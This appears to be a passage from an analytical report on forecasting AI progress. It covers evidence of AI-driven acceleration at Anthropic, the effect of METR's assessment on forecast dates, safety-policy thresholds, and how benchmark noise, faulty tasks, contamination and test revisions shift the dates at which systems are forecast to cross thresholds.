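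The main public evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI, which includes unreleased models. Since October 2025, AECI has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give values from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up fell to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR suggests that this figure is lower either because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

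Epoch AI's public scores allow a rough check. From Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Anthropic's best score rose by 12.9 points a year. From then to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it rose by 22.4 points a year, 1.7 times as fast. But if the second period ends twelve days earlier, with Claude Opus 4.8, the rate is 16.4 and the ratio is 1.3, so Fable 5 alone accounts for most of the apparent speed-up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could be read as a single jump in an otherwise steady trend, but thinks the internal models rule this out, since including the newest of them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

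*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that a pseudonymous blogger began in 2024, offers a less dramatic reading. The 2024 break occurred in OpenAI's models, which led the frontier at the time, and Anthropic's models showed nothing similar until late 2025. Each company has therefore doubled its pace once, and Anthropic may have sped up later just because it was later to adopt large-scale reasoning training. If AI assistance were speeding up research everywhere, OpenAI should have accelerated a second time.

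Epoch AI's scores give this reading some support. OpenAI's best score rose by about 12 points a year from o1 to GPT-5 and by about 16 from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 Pro, a difference small enough to be measurement error. But Anthropic's first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, scored 7.5 points above the company's best model from four months earlier. So Anthropic had at least part of the gain from reasoning well before October 2025.

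Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR's staff attribute perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI and are confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain it. They think other factors probably played a larger role in late 2025. Outsiders can't check the 80% estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The estimate deserves weight because METR saw the data and is independent of Anthropic, but the public evidence is consistent with a much smaller effect.

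The range of possible dates for crossing 190 on the ECI is wide. At the earlier pace, the crossing would come around the start of 2028. If the whole frontier is moving 1.4 times as fast, it would come in early September 2027, and at 1.9 times as fast, in mid-June 2027.

### Will the speed-up compound?

If AI assistance is the cause, better models should speed up research further, and any straight-line extrapolation would soon become unreliable. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates how much AI would have to help to double the overall pace. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

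Capability grows through larger training runs and better algorithms, and AI assistance mainly affects the algorithms. If computing power grows no faster than before, algorithmic progress has to more than double for overall progress to double. Cotra estimates that it has to speed up by a factor of 2.5 to 3, which fits if algorithms supplied between half and two thirds of the original growth. She widens the range to 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If experiments and labor matter equally, researchers' labor has to become 4 to 9 times as productive, the square of that factor. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra raises the estimate to about 10. Anthropic's staff informally report a factor of about 12.

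Because ideas get harder to find, a constant amount of AI help would speed up progress only for a while. The help has to keep growing to sustain the faster pace. Cotra says a simple extrapolation in which it keeps growing leads to superintelligence within a year. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

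### How the AI Futures Project moved its dates

Five days after METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, brought forward their forecasts of when a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive. This is roughly the point at which an AI company would do better with only AI researchers than with only the best human ones. In August, even Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress among them, gave this a 50% chance before 2029. In November, all of them thought it likely to happen during 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows development.

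They read METR's report as evidence that AI had raised the pace of progress by a factor of 1.7. (If the pace doubled and AI accounts for 80% of that increase on a logarithmic scale, AI's contribution is a factor of 2^0.8, or 1.74.) That would put progress five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Their August model had assigned a probability of less than 4% to a speed-up that large by November, even under Kokotajlo's settings. They then used several methods to estimate new dates.

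| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Straight line through models' skill at choosing research directions | July or September 2027 |
| Exponential curve through staff reports of how much AI helps | mid-2028 |
| Trend in how far Anthropic has automated its research tasks | late 2027 |
| Trend in the research speed-up gained per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Existing model, keeping only the runs that match a factor of 1.7 | February 2027 |

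The existing model simulates many possible futures. Lifland and colleagues kept the runs with a speed-up of about 1.7 in November 2026 and took their median date. This is a reasonable way to update, but it relies on the small fraction of runs that happened to match the report. When they also required a speed-up of only 1.2 in May, the median date moved later because this excluded many of the fastest runs.

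The dates agree fairly well, but they aren't independent evidence. Several are based on Anthropic's data, and the AI Futures Project calls METR's report the biggest reason for its revision. If nostalgebraist is right about the cause of the speed-up, much of the case for the revision disappears. The direction of the revision seems justified, since an event that was very unlikely under the model had apparently happened, but its size depends on evidence that only METR and Anthropic have seen.

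Researchers at Epoch AI have raised a more general objection to dates of this kind, which is that extrapolation can only cover abilities that current systems already have to some degree. If a job also needs an ability that they lack altogether, there is no score to extrapolate, and the trend in other abilities doesn't show when the missing one will appear. Choosing research directions and designing new evaluations could plausibly be such abilities, given how badly models did when METR asked them to design evaluations. The objection matters less for a threshold on a fixed benchmark, because developers can see what the tasks require, but it matters a great deal when someone takes the benchmark date as the date for automating a job.

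### Thresholds on the pace itself

Some safety policies use a change in the pace of AI progress as a threshold. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) propose a common minimum threshold of this kind for automated AI research. They want outsiders to be able to check it, whereas companies now often rely on private tests. They would set thresholds for cyberattacks and biological weapons by expected harm, but automated research could worsen many different risks, so there is no single route to harm that anyone could model.

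They propose choosing a measure of AI progress, such as the ECI, establishing its baseline trend and then checking whether a new model breaks that trend. They argue that a threshold on the observed pace of progress would cover the wording that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI already use.

Epoch AI's trend line shows how such a test might work. The range for 90% of new frontier models extends about six points above the line, and Claude Fable 5.2 falls just inside it, so it would not count as a break. The test would also be slow. If the pace doubled from 14 points a year to 28, the frontier would rise above the line by an extra 14 points a year, and it would take about five months for a typical record model to score above the range. If the pace rose by a factor of 1.4, it would take 13 months.

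The choice of baseline matters as much as the choice of measure. Doubling the pace of models without reasoning gives a threshold of 12 points a year, which the frontier passed in 2024 without much help from AI, while doubling the pace since then gives 28. Unlike a record score, a pace can also fall, so a company could cross the threshold and later drop below it.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for managing dangerous capabilities, addresses some of these problems. According to Cotra, the version in force since July 2026 sets two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to research. The speed-up must also be plausibly due to AI automating research rather than to more computing power or other inputs. The second condition would exclude the 2024 break. The word "expect" removes the delay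 by letting the company act before the scores show a doubling, but it also replaces a measurement with a forecast that outsiders can't easily check.

Within three months, the company gave several different answers about this threshold. In August it told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that the private version of the report had a central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

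In early November, Anthropic wrote in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra argued that METR's findings showed the company had already met it. In an amended filing on November 10, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

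The gap between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any of these estimates, so no measurement could have settled the date of the crossing. The second condition is uncertain too. If AI accounts for only 80% of a doubling, its contribution is about 1.7, and it is unclear from Cotra's summary of the policy whether that is enough. By relying on expected progress, Anthropic could declare the threshold met without resolving either point.

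## How much does noise in a benchmark move the date?

An error in a benchmark score moves the crossing date by roughly the size of the error divided by the rate of progress. If the best model scores 85% on a 500-task test and the top score rises 20 points a year, chance typically moves the date by up to a month. On a 40-task test, chance can move it by over three months. Faulty tasks, memorized answers and the choice of setup can move the date further, and repeating the test doesn't average out these errors.

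### From points to months

If a system has the same chance *s* of passing each of *n* tasks, the standard error of its score, which is the typical size of a chance error, is

SE = √( *s*(1 − *s*) / *n* )

A score of 85% on 500 tasks has a standard error of √(0.85 × 0.15 / 500) = 0.016, or 1.6 points. If scores rise 20 points a year, an error of that size shifts the date by 0.08 years, or about one month. On a test with 40 tasks, the size of Cybench, the standard error is 5.6 points, or 3.4 months. A 95% interval extends about twice as far on each side.

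The same chance error in a score shifts the date by more months near the ceiling, where progress slows. In the earlier example, the score is rising by 16 points a year when it passes 90% if the ceiling is 100%, but by only 2 points a year if the ceiling is 91%. On a 500-task test, the standard error at 90% is 1.3 points, so the typical error in the date is one month with the 100% ceiling and eight months with the 91% ceiling.

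### Two kinds of noise

When the same system takes the same test twice, its score changes a little. This run-to-run noise can cause or delay a threshold crossing on a fixed set of tasks. Task-sampling noise arises because the benchmark's builders could have chosen other tasks. It doesn't affect whether a system scores 90% on the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, but it matters to anyone who reads the score as a measure of software repair in general.

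For run-to-run noise, the figures of one month and 3.4 months are an upper bound. They assume that every task is a gamble with an 85% chance of success, whereas real systems pass some tasks every time and fail others every time. If *p*ᵢ is the chance of passing task *i*, the variance of the score between runs is

(1/*n*²) · Σ *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)

For a given average score, this sum is largest when the system has the same chance of passing every task. Suppose instead that it always passes 75% of the tasks, always fails 5% and has a 50% chance of passing each of the rest. Its average score is still 85%, but the standard error between runs falls to 1.0 points on 500 tasks and 3.5 points on 40, equivalent to 18 days and two months respectively. Averaging five runs, as Anthropic did for Mythos Preview, more than halves these figures.

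More runs do not reduce the error that comes from the choice of tasks. Even with unlimited runs on the same 500 tasks, this system's score would typically differ by 1.2 points from its success rate on all tasks of that kind. The true error is probably larger, because the tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from only 12 projects and tasks from the same project tend to be similar.

METR's data show the difference between the two kinds of noise. When METR changed evaluation software, it ran five models on the same tasks with both the old and new programs. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon went from 122 to 164 minutes, a change of about six weeks at 3.6 months per doubling. Some of that may come from the software, since two of the other models did significantly better with the old program. The 95% interval around the 122-minute figure ran from 56 to 247 minutes, or about four months either way. This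 range is wider than the change between programs because it also allows for a different choice of tasks.

### Why the first crossing tends to come early

The crossing date depends on the first eligible system to reach the threshold, so one system's lucky score can bring the date forward even if other systems are unlucky. Suppose ten systems would each average 85% over many runs, but each takes the test only once. On average, the highest of the ten scores is about 1.5 standard errors above 85%. With the run-to-run noise in the example, that is 1.5 points on 500 tasks, which makes the frontier look almost a month more advanced than it is. On 40 tasks, it is 5.4 points, or more than three months. The lucky score remains the record until a higher one replaces it.

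A developer can produce the same effect with a single model by testing several settings and reporting the best score. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 at six levels of reasoning effort, using the harness that preserves the model's reasoning between moves. Scores ranged from 96.7% to 99.9%. The third-highest effort level scored best, and the highest scored 98.6%. Only one of the six settings crossed a 99% threshold, so a test at maximum effort alone would have missed the crossing.

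A forecast can still give about the right date for the next record, because the past records also contain luck and a curve through them runs slightly high. The forecast goes wrong if someone reads the crossing date as the date when systems reliably have the ability, or if many more systems start taking the test, because the top score then tends to include more luck. With 100 equally good systems, the highest score is on average 2.5 standard errors too high. A question writer can remove much of the effect by requiring the system to reach the threshold again in a fresh run.

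### Faulty tasks

Suppose that 5% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified are impossible, the low end of Epoch AI's estimate that 5% to 10% are faulty. A system would then need to pass 94.7% of the remaining tasks to score 90% overall. If 8% were impossible, it would need to pass 97.8%. If scores on the sound tasks rise by 20 points a year, the system would cross the 90% threshold about three months later in the first case and five months later in the second, and the delays would be longer if progress slows near the top.

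Most of the defects OpenAI found in its audit make tasks harder. In 35.5% of the 138 audited tasks, the tests required details that the description didn't give. For example, one set of tests looks for a function called get_annotation, which the description doesn't mention, so a correct repair that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for work that the description didn't mention. One description mentions a single bug, but its tests come from a repair that fixed three.

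Faults can also raise scores. Epoch AI points out that a repair can pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified while introducing bugs that they don't cover. SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark that OpenAI recommended as a replacement, has the same problem. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* audits its 731 public tasks. An automated review with a final human check judged 27.4% of them broken, while engineers who reviewed the same suspect tasks put the share at 34.1%. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. For 9.4% of the benchmark, the engineers' most common complaint was that the tests were weak enough to let incomplete repairs pass.

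That leaves about a quarter of the benchmark with other faults, mostly ones that should make a task harder. A system that failed all of those tasks could not score above about 75%. The best models had reached 80.3%, so they must have passed some tasks the engineers considered broken. A forecaster therefore can't find the ceiling by subtracting the share of faulty tasks from 100%.

Scores on SWE-Bench Pro rose 57 points in eight months, so a five-point error in a score would move the estimated crossing date by only about three weeks.

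### Memorized answers and training for the test

Contamination, where a model's training data includes test tasks or their answers, makes the crossing date earlier. OpenAI noticed it when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that the company had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests require a new setting that the task description doesn't ask for. The model's written reasoning included the setting and roughly which software version introduced it.

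Those 31 tasks account for 6.2 points. If all of them were solved from memory, they would have brought the crossing forward by almost four months at 20 points a year. The true effect could be smaller, because a model can sometimes guess what a test requires, or larger, because memory can also help with ordinary tasks.

OpenAI had GPT-5 question other companies' models about each task over 15 turns, trying different approaches to draw out what they remembered. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of one task's description and the human-written fix when given only the task's ID number. This shows that the model had seen the answer, but it doesn't measure how many points it gained. Anthropic's test of Mythos Preview is better evidence of the size of the gain. The pass rate stayed about level when Anthropic excluded the suspect tasks, which suggests the gain was modest.

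Developers can also raise a score by training on similar tasks. This makes the model better at that kind of task, so the crossing is real, but it is weaker evidence of broader skill.

It is hard to tell from scores alone which of these has happened. About 15% of the tasks in METR's suite are public. In a March 2026 study, METR removed them and found that most models' 50% horizons changed by only 5% to 10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. At 3.6 months per doubling, that drop equals 2.7 months of progress. Almost all of it came from removing the RE-Bench tasks. Anthropic said it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR found no sign in simple checks that the model had memorized the RE-Bench ones. Those tasks are optimization problems, and the model is also unusually good at other problems of that kind. METR's researcher suspected that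 the drop mostly showed how much a few tasks can change a horizon.

### The setup can matter more than the noise

In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard setup and 100% with one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The record on the standard setup had risen by about 16 points in just over two months, from early September to Claude Fable 5.2's release in November. At that pace, the 30-point gap between the two setups equals four months of progress.

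The gap between the standard and adapted scores isn't noise, since the standard setup discards the model's reasoning between moves however many times the test is run. ARC Prize reports both scores because the standard setup compares models under equal conditions, while the adapted one measures what a model can do with the tools its developer built for it.

The setup can also change how much other settings affect the score. Going from low to maximum reasoning effort raised GPT-6 Astra's score from 17.5% to 62.7% with the standard setup, but changed it by less than a point with the adapted setup.

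Whether any system had crossed 90% by mid-November therefore depended on the setup, and press coverage doesn't always help a resolver choose between setups. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026), a Brazilian news report, has only the 100% figure in its headline. Elicitation made an even larger difference in the 2025 forecasts by Pimpale and colleagues, which included two dates for SWE-bench Verified that were 22 months apart.

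### Few long tasks at the top of METR's scale

Of the 228 tasks in the suite that METR used in early 2026, only 31 were eight hours or longer, and METR had measured human times for only 5 of those. Cotra counted 19 software engineering tasks of more than eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, but only 4 reliably.

The resulting interval for Opus 4.6, from 5.3 to 66 hours, shifts forecast dates by up to about 13 months from one end to the other, assuming the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. Every later crossing comes about four months later than the central estimate implies if the true horizon was 5.3 hours, and about nine months earlier if it was 66 hours. Intervals used to be about a factor of two in each direction, or 3.6 months.

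METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, but Thomas Kwa, who co-wrote the original time-horizon paper, said in a January 2026 note for METR that he had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise, because an unusually hard selection of tasks lowers every model's horizon. Even so, Kwa sees little point in caring whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, a 20% lead equals about one month of progress.

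The human completion times add more noise. In its March study, METR estimated that 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. METR probably overestimated the length of the tasks with the longest listed times, just as the highest of many noisy scores is likely to be too high. This makes the strongest models' horizons look longer than they are, so crossing dates based on them are too early.

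### How the analysis changes the horizon

The March study also tested METR's statistical choices, after METR found a mistake in one of them. The fitting procedure included regularization, a penalty on extreme values, which made every success curve a little too shallow. A strong model passes most of the tasks in the suite, so a shallower curve falls to 50% at a longer task length. Fixing the mistake cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less.

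METR found that several other choices matter as much or more. The table shows the effect of each as a delay, assuming the doubling time stays at 3.6 months.

| Change to the analysis | Drop in the 50% horizon | Delay to later crossings |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing the regularization, recent models | up to 20% | up to 1.2 months |
| Using another reasonable success curve, recent models | up to 35% | up to 2.2 months |
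| Leaving out public tasks, Opus 4.6 | 40% | 2.7 months |
| Capping task lengths at 8 hours, recent models | 10–15% | 0.5 to 0.8 months |
| Adjusting for noisy task lengths, Opus 4.6 | 25–40% | 1.5 to 2.7 months |

The choice of curve matters partly because a logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few careless failures there make the whole curve shallower. METR's researcher replaced Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes with perfect ones and refitted the curve. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the hypothetical model was strictly better than the real one. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours.

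For the last row, the researcher added artificial noise to the task lengths, measured how the horizon changed as the noise grew, and extrapolated back to zero noise. The method is rough, and the reduction in the horizon could plausibly be anywhere from nothing to 60%. The adjustment also brought the different curves closer together. With the standard curve, the adjusted horizon for Opus 4.6 was 7 hours 38 minutes, or 5 hours 20 minutes without the public tasks. The lower figure is at the bottom of the original interval.

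Most of these changes shorten the horizons and move the dates later, but METR considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than any of them.

### Can a company game the METR chart?

*How to game the METR plot*, an essay from late 2025, argues that people were inferring far too much from very few tasks. During 2025, the leading models' horizons rose through the range of one to four hours, and METR's suite then had only 14 tasks of that length. METR had also published the topics of these tasks, many of which were cybersecurity contests and machine-learning problems. A company could raise its model's horizon by training on more problems of those kinds, and might do so unintentionally because it wants to sell those skills anyway.

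The range from one to four hours spans two doublings, so there were about seven tasks per doubling. Roughly, then, solving one more task would raise the horizon by a seventh of a doubling, or 10%. At the pace METR originally reported, one doubling every seven months, that equals a month of progress. The effect on the fitted curve can also be larger. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed about 60% of the tasks between one and two hours, but its horizon was 59 minutes because it failed all six tasks between two and four hours.

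The essay also argues that the logistic curve produces the exponential trend almost automatically. The essay recovers the same trend from each model's overall accuracy, ignoring which tasks the model solved. A METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, replied that the curve isn't responsible, because fitting a straight line also gave exponential growth. The employee attributed the trend to task lengths being spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale and raw scores rising at a roughly steady rate. Another commenter estimated each horizon mainly from tasks of similar length and got wider intervals but much the same trend.

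These replies address the curve but not the complaint about the number and choice of tasks. One of the original paper's authors agreed that this was among the main limitations. Kwa argues that the long-run trend covers task lengths that differ by a factor of about 10,000, so an error in any one model's horizon hardly changes the slope. He concedes that this argument is weaker for recent progress, because a consistent error in the estimated lengths of the longer tasks could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025.

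Such an error would affect both the starting level and the slope of a forecast. Going from one hour in March 2025 to 12 hours eleven months later implies a doubling every 3.1 months. At that pace, the horizon would take about 12 more months to reach a working month of 167 hours. METR's noise adjustment lowers the 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes but hardly changes the horizons of models before Opus 4.5. This increases the doubling time to 3.8 months and the wait to almost 17 months. The lower starting point accounts for two of the five extra months, and the slower pace accounts for the other three.

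## What happens to a forecast when the test changes?

A forecast date can move by months because an evaluator revised the test, even if no AI system has improved. In January 2026, METR changed the tasks it uses to measure time horizons and the software that runs them, and its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days. For a threshold five doublings away, that change alone moves the forecast date almost six months earlier. Forecasters can convert old scores into new ones if enough systems have taken both versions of a test, but there are rarely enough. Other changes make a forecast question impossible to answer.

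### From 170 tasks to 228

METR removed 15 of the 170 tasks in version 1.0 of its suite and added 73 to make version 1.1. It also changed the definition, the human time or both for 53 tasks. The tasks it removed or rewrote generally had confusing descriptions, scoring errors or loopholes that let a model pass without doing the work. Seven models have a published horizon on both versions.

| Model | Version 1.0, minutes | Version 1.1, minutes | Change |
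|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 0314 | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 1106 | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

Scores fell for the two GPT-4 versions and rose for the five newer models, so the line through them became steeper. How much this changes a forecast depends on which part of the trend the forecaster extends.

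| Trend through models since | Doubling time, 1.0 | Doubling time, 1.1 | Five doublings, 1.0 | Five doublings, 1.1 | Shift in the date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 195.8 days | 196.5 days | 979 days | 983 days | 4 days later |
| 2023 | 165.3 days | 130.8 days | 827 days | 654 days | 173 days earlier |
| 2024 | 108.9 days | 88.6 days | 545 days | 443 days | 102 days earlier |

The long-term trend hardly changed, but it combines measurements from two test suites. METR did not rerun GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on the new suite, so it reused their horizons from the old one.

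These shifts come from the slope alone. If the threshold is a fixed number of hours, the starting level matters too. For example, a threshold of 154 hours, close to a working month, is five doublings above Claude Opus 4.5's original horizon. The revision raised that model's horizon by 11%, which moves the forecast date another 19 days earlier. If the forecast starts from GPT-5, whose horizon rose by 55%, the additional shift is 83 days.

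The revision changed which model first crossed three hours. On version 1.0, it was Claude Opus 4.5, whose result METR published on December 19, 2025. On version 1.1, it was GPT-5, which came out in August 2025. In March 2026, the statistical correction by METR (2026) cut recent horizons by up to 20%, with no change to tasks or software. A cut of 16% would put GPT-5 back below three hours.

METR considers the new suite better. It has a clear advantage for forecasting because its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, make estimates of the strongest models' horizons less uncertain. The upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was 4.4 times the central estimate on the old suite and is 2.3 times on the new one. If the true horizon were at the upper limit, a forecast that started from the central estimate and assumed a doubling every 131 days would be about nine months too late on the old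 suite and about five months too late on the new one.

The new doubling time of 131 days lies just inside the old confidence interval of 129 to 211 days. This offers limited reassurance because, as METR points out, the interval allows for an entirely new set of tasks, whereas 155 of the new suite's 228 tasks come from the old one. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones, and says it had no rigid rule for choosing them.

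### Tasks or software?

The old software, Vivaria, was METR's own. The new program, Inspect, comes from the UK AI Security Institute. METR ran three models on every combination of old and new tasks with old and new software, which gives these horizons in minutes:

| Model | Old tasks, old software | New tasks, old software | Old tasks, new software | New tasks, new software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
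| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6 | 6.0 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 56 | 59 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 116 | 78 | 119 |

For o3, changing the tasks first adds 23%, and changing the software then adds 3%. If the software changes first, it subtracts 17%, and changing the tasks then adds 53%. Averaged over the two orders, the task change adds 37% and the software change subtracts 8%. For GPT-4o, whichever change comes first appears to account for most of the drop, so these figures can't separate the two causes.

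GPT-4 0314 gives a cleaner comparison because METR reran it on the new tasks with the old software before the model was withdrawn, so its 35% fall can't be due to Inspect. METR concludes that, overall, the tasks and random variation between runs explain most of the changes, and the software explains a small share. The evidence supports this for the new suite, where switching software changed the results for o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 3% or less. But results on the old suite show that a software change can affect one model and barely affect another, so a forecaster shouldn't apply the same correction to every model.

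### Converting old scores into new ones

Linking means using systems with scores on both versions to work out how one scale maps onto the other. The simplest link is a straight line:

*g*(new score) = *α* + *β* · *g*(old score) + *ε*

Here *g* is the forecaster's scale, such as the logarithm for time horizons or the logit for percentages, and *ε* is each system's error. If the slope *β* is 1, the revision shifts every system by the same amount, so the pace of progress stays the same and only the starting level needs correcting. If *β* is 1.2, every gain on the old scale looks 20% larger on the new one.

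A least-squares line fitted to the logarithms of METR's seven pairs has a slope of 1.26. Dividing the old doubling time of 165 days by 1.26 gives the new doubling time of 131 days. The change of scale is therefore enough to explain the faster trend, although the two trends use slightly different sets of models.

This line converts ten minutes to about six minutes, leaves one hour about the same, and converts four hours to almost six. Individual models typically differ from the line by a factor of about 1.3, equivalent to seven weeks of progress. The line was fitted to models with horizons of five minutes to five hours, and outside that range the conversion soon becomes hard to believe. For example, it would turn the 154-hour threshold into about 580 hours.

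A forecaster also has to decide whether to convert the threshold to the new scale. If the goal is to estimate when models can do four hours of human work, the forecaster should keep the threshold at four hours and accept the new date, because the better suite gives a better estimate. But to check a forecast made on the old suite, the forecaster should convert the threshold along with the scores. Otherwise the forecast could look too slow only because the same models score higher on the new suite.

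Costa fitted the same kind of link in an audit of public evidence up to August 12, 2026, and got a slope of 1.206 on seven systems, with a 95% interval from 1.021 to 1.390. This is lower than 1.26, probably because METR had by then corrected its statistics, which shortened recent horizons. Applied to the wait of 827 days, Costa's slope brings the threshold 141 days closer. The ends of the interval bring it 17 and 232 days closer, so seven systems are too few to estimate the shift precisely.

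Costa also left out one system at a time, and the slope stayed between 1.126 and 1.275. That check misses a weakness in the data. The standard error of a fitted slope is

SE(*β*) = *s* / √( Σ(*x*ᵢ − *x̄*)² )

where *s* is the typical miss, *x*ᵢ is a system's old score on the chosen scale and *x̄* is the average of those scores. Systems far from the average have the most influence, and in METR's published pairs the two GPT-4 versions supply 63% of the sum. If both are left out, the slope drops from 1.26 to 1.03. The five remaining models, all from 2025, simply have horizons about 23% longer on the new suite, which brings a later crossing about 40 days closer.

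Five models are too few to rule out a steeper slope. But the revision changed the slope largely by lowering the horizons of GPT-4-era models, which are only a few minutes long, and GPT-4o's horizon fell in the same way. A forecaster who extends only the most recent part of the trend has little reason to move a date by the full 173 days.

### The slope depends on the scale

The slope relating new scores to old ones also depends on whether scores are expressed in logits or percentages. Suppose two systems score 80% and 90% on an old test, and a harder test lowers each system's logit by 1. The new scores are 60% and 77%. The slope is 1 on the logit scale, but in percentage points the gap between the systems grows from 10 to 17, so the slope is 1.7.

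Real scores show the same effect. For the six systems that Costa compared on MMLU and MMLU-Pro, the slope is 0.98 on the logit scale, 1.04 on the probit scale, 1.31 in raw percentages and 1.98 on a logarithmic scale. A forecaster who converted a threshold using raw percentages would conclude that gains are about a third larger on the new test, while one who used logits would conclude that all scores shift by about the same amount. The two tests may also measure slightly different abilities, since MMLU-Pro has different questions, more answer options and more demanding reasoning.

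### How many systems a link needs

The power of a statistical test is its chance of detecting a real difference. With six or seven systems, Costa's links have 80% power only if the true slope differs from 1 by at least about 25%. At the slopes Costa observed, the METR link has 63% power and the MMLU link has 6%. Because 6% is barely above the 5% false-alarm rate, the MMLU link's logit slope of nearly 1 is weak evidence that the two tests share a scale.

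If the noise and the spread of scores stay the same, detecting a 10% departure would take about 31 systems scored on both versions of the test for METR's revision, and about 23 for MMLU. An undetected departure of that size would make the five-doubling date wrong by about two and a half months.

METR had scored only 33 models on version 1.0, and some were no longer publicly available. It re-estimated 14 of the 33. Re-estimating 31 would have meant rerunning almost every model it had scored. An evaluator could rerun fewer models by choosing in advance which systems to score on both versions and spreading them widely across the old scale, since the standard error depends on the spread as well as the number. Costa recommends such a panel, with systems from several model families. The evaluator would need continued access to old models, which companies regularly withdraw.

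### Seven systems with both compute and a horizon

Linking solves only part of the problem if the forecast also needs another measurement of the same systems. Predicting time horizons from training compute, for example, requires systems with both figures. Of the 62 systems Costa audited, 43 have a compute estimate and 26 have a METR horizon, but only seven have both. All 35 open-weight systems, whose trained parameters anyone can download, have a compute estimate but no horizon. Of the 27 closed systems, 19 have no compute estimate, including all those released in 2026.

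Companies decide what to disclose, so these gaps aren't random. A curve fitted to the seven complete cases would therefore describe older closed models, and a forecaster would have to assume that the newest ones follow the same relationship.

The evidence also comes from few sources. Of the 71 quantitative results that Costa counted as substantive, 52, or 73%, come from METR's version 1.1. Since 52 is exactly twice the number of systems with METR horizons (26), these results are apparently a 50% and an 80% horizon for each system, both taken from the same fitted curve. Costa calculates that the record is as concentrated as if it came from 1.85 equally represented sources. If METR has overestimated the length of its longest tasks, the error affects all 52 results, and collecting more like them won't average it out.

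Costa chose the 62 systems partly because the planned compute analysis required them, and the audit lists four known systems that it leaves out. Its percentages therefore can't be used as estimates for the whole field. A broader collection, such as the 38 benchmarks behind the Rosetta Stone paper, would look less concentrated. The 73% figure is more informative about time horizons, where forecasters depend on one organization.

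The links use ordinary least squares, which treats the old scores as exact. Noise in those scores usually lowers the fitted slope, so the true slope for METR's revision could be steeper than 1.206. Costa also had only public data, and the companies may be able to link their own tests much better.

### When a question loses its answer

In the 2025 AI Digest survey, the median forecaster gave a 40% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for persuasion from medium to high. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April, which left the question without an answer. Better forecasting of AI progress would not have helped, because a full forecast for such a question also requires estimating the chance that the company keeps the category.

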